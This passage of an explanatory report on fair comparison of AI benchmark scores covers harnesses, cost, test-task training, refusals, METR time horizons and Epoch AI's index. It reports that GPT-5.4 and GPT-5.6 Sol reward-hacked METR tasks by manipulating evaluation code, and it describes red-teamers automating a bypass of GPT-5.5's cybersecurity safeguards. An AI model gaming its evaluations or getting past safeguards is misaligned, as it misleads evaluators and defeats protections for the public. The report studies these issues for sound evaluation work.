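| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across harnesses, while scores within a harness varied by only 2.5 to 5 points across models. The three models also ranked in a different order under each harness.

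The harness effect looks real, because every model improved at each step. The evidence that the models' ranking changes between harnesses is much weaker. If scores vary between runs about as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found on the full benchmark, the average of two runs on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The best and worst of three equally good models would then typically differ by about 4 points by chance, so the grid doesn't establish that any of these models is better than another in any harness.

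Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Any experiment designed that way is likely to find that the harness matters more than the model. They say that their ratio of harness variance to model variance, 7.8 to 1, is not universal.

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) got nearly the opposite result in November. It paired nine models with five harnesses and had each of the 45 systems sort scattered records, such as notes from several meetings, into folders. The models' average scores spanned 27.2 points out of 100. No harness changed the average score across models by more than 0.7 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs.

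These nine models included small, cheap ones as well as strong ones, so we would expect a wide spread. All five harnesses were complete, working tools, while the other study included a bare harness. The tasks may also depend less on the harness, because each involved only 36 to 60 records, which an agent could reopen if it lost track, whereas a player who forgets the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to rediscover them.

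A harness can also help some models and hurt others, and an average across models can hide this. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model in the study, scored 77.8 on the meeting notes in DeepSeek's harness and 70.3 in Codex, its own developer's harness. That is a gap of 7.5 points, while three repeat runs of another model on those tasks were within 0.3 points of each other.

The two studies are compatible. How much the harness matters depends on how different the harnesses are, how different the models are, and how much the task relies on memory and recovery from mistakes. A hospital therefore can't correct for the harness by subtracting a general figure from a company's score.

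To separate the effects of the model and the harness, a tester can run at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, keeping the tasks, scoring and limits the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend this grid, along with a "harness card" on which developers list the tools, memory, retry rules and checks behind a published score. The card takes less work, but readers can only use it to see that two harnesses differ, not how many points that difference added or removed.

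### Comparing at the same cost or the same score

A system given more computing time can try more approaches and check more of its work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a simulated cyberattack in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. The 59% is the largest gain, not the typical one, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it is relative or in percentage points. Either way, the result of a test stopped at 10 million tokens would partly reflect the token limit, not just the system's ability. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound on what the system can do.

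Suppose two assistants answer hard questions about patients with many prescriptions, and a hospital can choose how much to spend on each answer.

| Spending on each answer | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 70% right | 60% right |
| $1 | 75% right | 85% right |

One way to compare systems built for different purposes is to give them the same budget. But if Assistant A is better at 10 cents and Assistant B is better at $1, a tester could make either one win by choosing the budget.

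Another way to compare the systems is to fix a score and work out how much each one costs to reach it. If B gains the same number of points each time the spending doubles, it reaches 70% at about 25 cents and 75% at about 40 cents. A is therefore cheaper if the hospital needs 70% of answers to be right, and B is cheaper if it needs 75%. If it needs 80%, A may not reach that score at any price.

The better method depends on the user. A hospital with a fixed budget should compare systems' scores at that budget, while one that needs a minimum accuracy should compare the cost of reaching it. A single score for each system is enough only when extra spending no longer changes it much.

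OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success for tasks that a system can attempt repeatedly. If each attempt costs $5 and independently has a 10% chance of succeeding, a success costs $50 on average. That figure is suitable for hacking, because attackers can tell when they have broken in, but it would mislead the pharmacist, who could pay for ten answers without knowing which was right.

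Cost comparisons depend on the settings used for each model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost. OpenAI ran Astra below its highest reasoning setting but Fable at its maximum. Fable might have scored nearly as well at a lower setting for much less money. A fairer comparison would plot each model's score against its cost at every setting.

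Giving two systems the same budget doesn't correct for a difference in harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower in the standard harness than with the adapter, even though the standard run cost about six times as much.

### Choosing a setup to fit the claim

OpenAI's playbook divides the claims that testers make into three kinds, each of which needs a different setup.

| Claim | Suitable setup | Risk if the setup is wrong |
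|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** the system can do this kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The test misses something the system can do |
| **Controlled comparison:** one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance | The gap comes from the setup |
| **Safeguard strength:** the protections withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest attack that such an attacker could credibly make | The protections look stronger than they are |

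Using the same harness for every model suits a controlled comparison because differences between harnesses can't then explain a gap in scores. But a shared harness can understate what a model can do, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it runs them under conditions they weren't trained for.

A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a system can do a task than a low score is that it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is good evidence that it can solve these games, provided nobody built the answers into the harness. The 70.3% is only weak evidence that it can't solve the rest, since it might have solved them with a different harness.

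Even for comparisons, a shared harness may not be neutral. Some models may work better in it than others, so the ranking applies only to that harness. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex as a shared harness for coding agents, which could favour OpenAI's models. The folder-sorting study gives only mixed evidence for this. GPT-6.1 Sol had its lowest average score in Codex, but so did two of the three Claude models. To guard against such bias, a tester could use several harnesses from different developers and check whether the ranking changes.

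To test safeguards, the tester has to work like an attacker. OpenAI describes how experts at the UK institute found a way around GPT-5.5's protections that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The experts then used Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically and kept applying it after the system blocked a request. A tester who had only typed in the requests and counted refusals could have reported that the safeguards worked well. OpenAI also warns that testers can exaggerate a danger by giving the attack a larger budget than real attackers would have.

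The pharmacist's hospital mostly needs a controlled comparison of complete products, each tested in the harness the hospital's staff would use. The result would show which assistant to buy, but not which company has the better model.

### Practising for the test

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular test. Suppose one company trains its assistant on 50,000 practice questions about drug interactions, in the same format as the hospitals' benchmark, while a rival trains its assistant on general medical texts. Neither assistant has seen the benchmark's questions, but the first will probably score higher.

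In *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt use the term *training on the test task* for training a model on the kind of question a test asks. It differs from contamination, in which the model was trained on the test's own questions or answers. Training on similar questions is legitimate and may make the assistant more useful. It becomes a problem when someone takes the higher score as proof that one model is better at medicine in general.

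Training a model on the test task is harder to detect than training it on the test questions. New questions can expose a model that has memorised the old ones, but a model trained on the format will do well on new questions in that format too. The tester has to change the kind of task and see whether the advantage remains.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the benchmark's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with two other models.

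Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, also compared individual games. In one built around common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before moving. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right, since practice on many puzzles could teach a model useful ways to explore new ones.

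Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed giving every model the same preparation before testing it. The tester would train each model in the same way on, say, 5,000 practice questions that are not on the test. A model that has already practised heavily should gain little, while one that has the knowledge but doesn't know the format could catch up. Any remaining gap in scores is less likely to come from unequal practice.

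Giving models equal preparation for a test can change their rankings considerably. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that different benchmarks produced much more similar rankings after equal preparation, as we would expect if much of the earlier difference came from models having been trained for different tests. However, similar rankings can still be wrong about which model is better. The extra training might also favour models that learn quickly from a few thousand examples, which is not quite the same ability as answering well.

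Preparing a model in this way means changing its weights, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Some companies sell further training as a service, but the company controls the method and the customer may not know what it changes. Two companies' services could prepare models quite differently using the same 5,000 questions. A tester with only black-box access can instead put the same worked examples into every system's prompt. That helps with an unfamiliar format, but a few examples can't make up for the thousands that a rival's model was trained on.

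If the hospital plans to use the assistant as sold, it may not want equal preparation, because the company's training is part of what it is paying for. It should test the finished product on realistic cases. Equal preparation is more useful to a hospital that intends to train an open-weight model on its own records and is choosing which one to start with.

### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

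Safeguards can make one system score lower than another of equal ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

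Suppose a tester gives both versions 100 cybersecurity tasks. Mythos solves 80. Fable refuses 30 and solves 56 of the other 70. If refusals count as failures, the scores are 80% and 56%, a difference that could look like the gap between two generations of models.

Leaving out the refused tasks gives a fair score only if they are about as hard as the rest. Here they are, so Fable's 56 out of 70 is also 80%. But if Fable refused the 30 hardest tasks, of which Mythos solves only 12, it would solve 68 of the remaining 70. Its score on the tasks it attempted would then be 97%, well above the model's 80% on the full test.

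The tester should therefore publish the number of refusals with both scores. A security firm that has access only to Fable should count refusals as failures, because Fable won't complete those tasks. Someone estimating how much damage the model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards should test Mythos, or treat Fable's score as a lower bound. For a hospital, a refusal to discuss overdoses could matter as much as a wrong answer, since pharmacists sometimes need that information urgently.

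The Agents' Last Exam result has a similar complication. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used. IBTimes UK doesn't explain why the fallback model was used, and safeguards are only one possible reason.

Excluding the nine tasks can affect the comparison considerably. If Fable averaged 50% on the other 113, its average on all 122 could be anywhere from 46.3%, if it had scored zero on the nine, to 53.7%, if it had scored full marks. Astra's 5.5-point lead could then be as small as 1.8 points or as large as 9.2. Scoring both models on the same 113 tasks would be a fairer test of the models. For a customer, a better test would score the complete product on all 122, including the fallback model's output.

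### Specialised and general systems

Some systems are built for such different work that they can't take the same test in the same way. In protein design, for example, some specialised models work in the opposite direction from AlphaFold, proposing sequences that should fold into a chosen shape or stick to a chosen target. A general assistant can also propose sequences, and it can read papers about the target, write programs and use a specialised model as a tool.

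Suppose a laboratory wants proteins that bind to a particular virus. The general system proposes 20 designs, of which three bind. The specialised model proposes 1,000, of which 50 bind. The general system has the higher success rate, 15% compared with 5%, but the specialised one produces far more working proteins.

Which system is better value depends on the cost of laboratory tests. If the general system's work costs $2,000 and the specialised model's costs $100, the cost per working protein is about equal when each test costs $50. At $100 a test, a working protein costs about $1,330 with the general system and $2,000 with the specialised one. At $20 a test, it costs about $800 with the general system and $400 with the specialised one. The laboratory might also save money by testing only the specialised model's most promising designs, so a fair comparison should let each system choose which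 designs to submit.

To measure how much biology a general model has learned, a researcher should remove its specialised tools and give it the same information about the target as the specialised model, preferably for a target that became known after both were trained. If the general system could still use the specialised model, a correct answer could have come from either one. Running the general system with and without that tool would show how much the tool contributes.

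A laboratory that only wants working proteins has no reason to forbid the tool. It should compare the complete workflows it could adopt, including staff time, on the same targets. A government agency worried about dangerous proteins should also allow the AI system and the tool to be used together in its tests, because a malicious user could combine them.

In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models in the same harness on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. The shared harness makes the first result a controlled comparison among general models. Anthropic doesn't say that the specialised systems used that harness, so the second result is better read as a comparison of complete systems. Neither result shows whether Fable reacts quickly enough for a factory's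 production line or costs too much to run all day.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a purpose-built system from Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness. Competition entries have to run under strict computing limits, and the winning ones are open source and work offline. The similar scores don't mean that the two systems are equally capable, because the Tufa Labs system was built for these puzzles and Astra had far more computing power. But someone who needs to solve such puzzles without sending data to an outside company can't use Astra, so the Tufa Labs score is the relevant one for them.

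## Putting systems and tests on one scale

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether this year's assistant is better than the one it bought two years ago. The old assistant was tested on a benchmark where every new assistant scores close to 100%. The company has since withdrawn the old assistant, so nobody can run a newer test on it. The hospital has scores from two different tests and no direct way to compare them.

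Exam boards had this problem long before AI companies did, because students who sit different papers may compete for the same university places. Their usual solution is *item response theory*, which estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Its basic formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P(correct) is the chance that a system answers a question correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The system's ability and the question's difficulty are on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. The slope, a, controls how quickly the chance rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. If a is 1, a system has a 73% chance of answering correctly when its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and a 27% chance when it is one unit below.

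### Linking two tests through a third system

Suppose system X took only test 1, system Y took only test 2, and system Z took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all questions within a test are equally hard and a is 1.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | Not taken |
| Y | Not taken | 50% |
| Z | 50% | 27% |

X and Y are equally able, although X scored 73% and Y scored 50%, because Y took a harder test. We can compare the tests because Z took both. Z scored 50% on test 1, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. It scored 27% on test 2, so test 2 is one unit above its ability and therefore one unit harder than test 1. If we set test 1's difficulty at 0, test 2's is 1. X's 73% on test 1 puts its ability one unit above that test's difficulty, at 1. Y's 50% on test 2 puts its ability level with that test's difficulty, also at 1.

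Now suppose Z's developer had trained it specially for test 2, and it scored 50% there too. The two tests would look equally hard, so test 2's estimated difficulty would fall to 0, and Y's estimated ability would fall with it. X would wrongly appear one unit ahead of Y, although neither of them had changed. Nobody could detect this error from the four scores alone, because the formula fits them perfectly in both cases.

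Linking therefore fails when the shared system is specialised. Using more shared systems helps if only a few of them are specialised. If ten systems took both tests and one had been trained for test 2, its score would stand out from the other nine. But if all ten had been trained for test 2, which could easily happen with a popular new benchmark, test 2 would look easier than it is and no system's score would stand out.

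### Epoch AI's index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then adjusted every ability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones.

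The formula depends only on differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and fairly easy benchmark. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. This is a good fit for such a simple formula, although the wide range of models helps. The estimates are less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are, because few models had done well on them.

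Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks according to an Epoch AI overview. The scale is now fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and each model's score comes with a 90% interval. Epoch AI's description of the method uses two equally difficult benchmarks to show why slopes matter. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. A rise of 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI is therefore a smaller improvement in capability than the same rise on WeirdML.

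Google DeepMind funded the 2025 paper and employed two of its five authors, and the ranking includes Google's models. Epoch AI says the index is its own independent product. Outsiders can check the calculation themselves, because the code is public and the original calculation takes only seconds. The scores that go into it are much harder to check. Some come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, but others come from developers and outside leaderboards that use different harnesses. If a developer's better harness raises a model's score, the formula counts the increase as greater ability.

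#### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models, then the one that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first combination was a general factor that explained about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at agent tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models, hence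 the name "Claudiness".

A general factor could mean that one underlying ability improves performance on everything, or that developers work on many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to a hospital with an unusual task. A high index is good evidence that the assistant will manage the task if there is one underlying ability, but it may be no evidence if there are many separate skills, because the developer may never have worked on anything similar.

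Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI says that a specialised model can have a low general index and still be excellent at its own job, and warns that developers can inflate the index by optimising for particular benchmarks.

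Like any ranking, the index doesn't show whether a system is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

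METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable human times, it relies on experts' estimates. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a March note on its assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve as

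P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope. This is the item-response formula again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR bases task difficulties on human performance and fits each agent's curve separately. Special training for Z in the earlier example could therefore have exaggerated Z's own horizon, but it could not have changed the comparison between X and Y.

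A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for four hours, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The agent's chance of success also varies between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

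Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did less well when the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

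### How cheating changed GPT-5.4's result

In April 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours if reward hacks counted as successes, and about 5.7 hours if they counted as failures, which is METR's standard practice. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith describes the hacks as attempts to manipulate the evaluation code.

METR looks for reward hacks after an agent has finished all its runs, typically about 1,000. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. When they re-score a success as a failure, the agent's success rate on that task falls, and METR's fitted curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

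A fairly small number of hacks can halve a time horizon, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a curve with a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, an agent with a 13-hour horizon completes 57% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 5.7-hour horizon completes 45%. Reclassifying about one run in eight on tasks of this length would account for the whole difference. At the growth rate METR reported in November, the difference between the two horizon estimates equals about four months of AI progress.

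The correction also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, slightly less than GPT-5.4's higher estimate and twice its lower one. Neither order is certain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

The lower estimate is the better guide for a customer who wants the work done, because an agent that fools the scoring program hasn't done it. But it may understate the agent's ability, since GPT-5.4 might have completed some of those tasks properly if it had found no way to cheat. METR could leave out the hacked runs, but that would be fair only if those tasks were about as hard as the rest, as with the refused tasks in the previous section.

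The scoring rule made an even bigger difference for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives its horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is far beyond the range METR considered reliable. Anyone comparing published time horizons should first check that they use the same scoring rule.

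### Objections to the time horizon

#### The choice of tasks

METR's suite had only about 230 tasks in March 2026, so a model's horizon can depend heavily on which tasks the suite includes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version had just six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and most of them came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's horizon by training the model on such contests.

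METR's estimates can change substantially with the choice of tasks. When it expanded the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). METR accepts that task choice is the largest source of uncertainty. It says its confidence intervals allow for this, often by a factor of two in each direction.

METR also checked whether models scored higher because roughly 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving these out changed most models' horizons by no more than 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores were genuine, because nearly all the difference came from a few optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such tasks in other tests too.

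Others object that the tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a program can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. METR had listed these differences itself. It says agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

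In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's results with data from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's results and Epoch AI's index gives a task length 33 times OpenAI's. Part of the gap is probably because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's researchers know their own code and would finish sooner. Naam says that experts may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a threefold gap.

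The type of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the software that runs its models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same growth outside software, in areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A pharmacist therefore can't assume that an assistant with a 27-hour horizon in software can do even a one-hour medication review.

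#### The human times

Witkin also argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR replies that it hires skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. It agrees that its times are probably too long for someone doing the same work in their own job, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

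The times are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. METR averages only successful attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the growth from one model to the next would look the same. The trend is therefore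 more trustworthy than any single horizon. This would not hold if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

#### The range of lengths

In March 2026, none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An agent that completes most of the longest tasks could have almost any time horizon longer than those tasks.

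Near this limit, the estimate also depends more on the shape of the curve. METR reran its analysis as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because its few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and extended it at the long end. Several other reasonable curves that METR tried lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In November, METR added longer tasks to address the shortage.

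### Rating tasks by what they demand

A third approach scores each task on many separate demands instead of giving it one overall difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of applied science and judging what one does and doesn't know. According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, the language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale, following a written guide.

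A question about the right dose for a small child with kidney disease might be rated 4 for applied science, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning. Researchers can estimate a system's ability on each scale from how its success rate falls as that demand rises, and these abilities together make up its profile. An assistant might cope with applied science up to level 4 but quantitative reasoning only up to level 2, which would be a reason to check its arithmetic.

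The researchers also trained a separate program, called an *assessor*, to predict from a question's ratings whether a particular system will answer it correctly. This is closer to what the pharmacist needs than an average score, because it gives a prediction for each question. The assessor predicted results well on new questions and on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. It did better than programs that used the question's text, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that about 88% of predictions were correct for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

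To judge the 88%, we need to know how often those models were right. If a system answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. The models are also old, and a hospital would need to build a new assessor for its own assistant. It could do this with black-box access, since the method requires only questions, ratings and marked answers.

### Whether the scale means the same for every system

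All three scales are fair only if a given ability means the same thing in systems with different training. In psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits, this is called *measurement invariance*. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where x is the test result, w is the ability or trait, v is the group the test-taker belongs to, and F is the distribution of results. Once we know a system's ability, learning who developed it should not help us predict its score. The specially trained Z breaks this rule. Its result on test 1 implied a score of 27% on test 2, but it got 50%.

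Researchers have tested measurement invariance by giving language models personality tests designed for people. They assume that each answer depends on a trait, such as extraversion, and estimate how strongly each question reflects it. If a question reflects the trait strongly in people but weakly in language models, the same total score can't mean the same thing for both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) reports that a personality test failed this check. A chatbot with a high extraversion score therefore isn't extraverted in the way a person with that score is.

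Psychometricians can also check whether a single question is fair to two groups. They match test-takers from the groups by ability, then see whether one group still does better on the question. This is hard to do with AI systems. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) considers the method for benchmarks translated into several languages, but points out that the language itself affects how well a model performs, so it is unclear how to match the groups. It instead checks whether the questions keep the same order of difficulty in every language. Comparing developers raises a similar problem, because matching their systems by ability requires some questions already known to be fair to both. Having few frontier systems to compare makes this harder.

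Epoch AI's index does not fully meet the standard. If a Claude model and another company's model have the same index, the Claude model will probably do better on software and worse on mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Knowing the developer therefore helps to predict a model's test scores even when its index is known. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each had general and mathematics indices within a point of each other.

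METR uses the same human times for every system, but a task can be harder for one system than for another. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when METR left out the public tasks, while most other models' horizons hardly changed. Even if its scores were entirely legitimate, a 12-hour horizon meant something different for Opus 4.6 than it would have for a model with more even abilities.

Demand profiles deal best with specialised systems, at least in principle. A model trained mainly for software would have high abilities on some scales and low ones on others, instead of a single misleading average. But a system that has practised a benchmark's format may still do better than its profile predicts, because familiarity with the format isn't one of the 18 demands. Researchers could test for this by building an assessor from the results of several developers' systems and trying it on a system from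 another developer. If its predictions were consistently too high or too low, that system would perform differently from the others with the same profile.

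## Checking a single answer directly

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon measure how capable a system is overall. A pharmacist who asks an assistant whether a patient can take two drugs together needs to know whether that one answer is right. The quickest check is to ask another assistant. If the answers match, the pharmacist can be more confident, but how much more depends on whether the two assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

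### When two assistants agree

Suppose two assistants each get 90% of questions right, and every question has four options. The table shows how 1,000 questions might turn out. With unrelated errors, the assistants are rarely both wrong, and when they are, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time. With shared errors, each assistant is wrong on half of the questions the other gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time.

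| Out of 1,000 questions | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 6.7 | 20 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 3.3 | 30 |
| **Share of matching answers that are wrong** | **0.4%** | **3.4%** |

The pharmacist can see only whether the answers match. A match cuts the risk of error from 10% to 0.4% if the two assistants' errors are unrelated, but only to 3.4% if they share some errors. Even then, the second assistant is worth asking, because it gives a different answer on 70 of the 100 questions that the first gets wrong.

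The 60% comes from a study of real models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

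Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models of similar size or design. But choosing assistants from different companies doesn't guarantee independent answers. One Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, design and size.

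Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. For the pharmacist's assistants, it is 81.3%. The pair with shared errors agrees on 88% of questions, so its CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or 0.36, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical answers. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided don't count as opposites.

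Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, agreement between two of today's leading systems is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two mediocre ones with the same error rate.

### How much five opinions are worth

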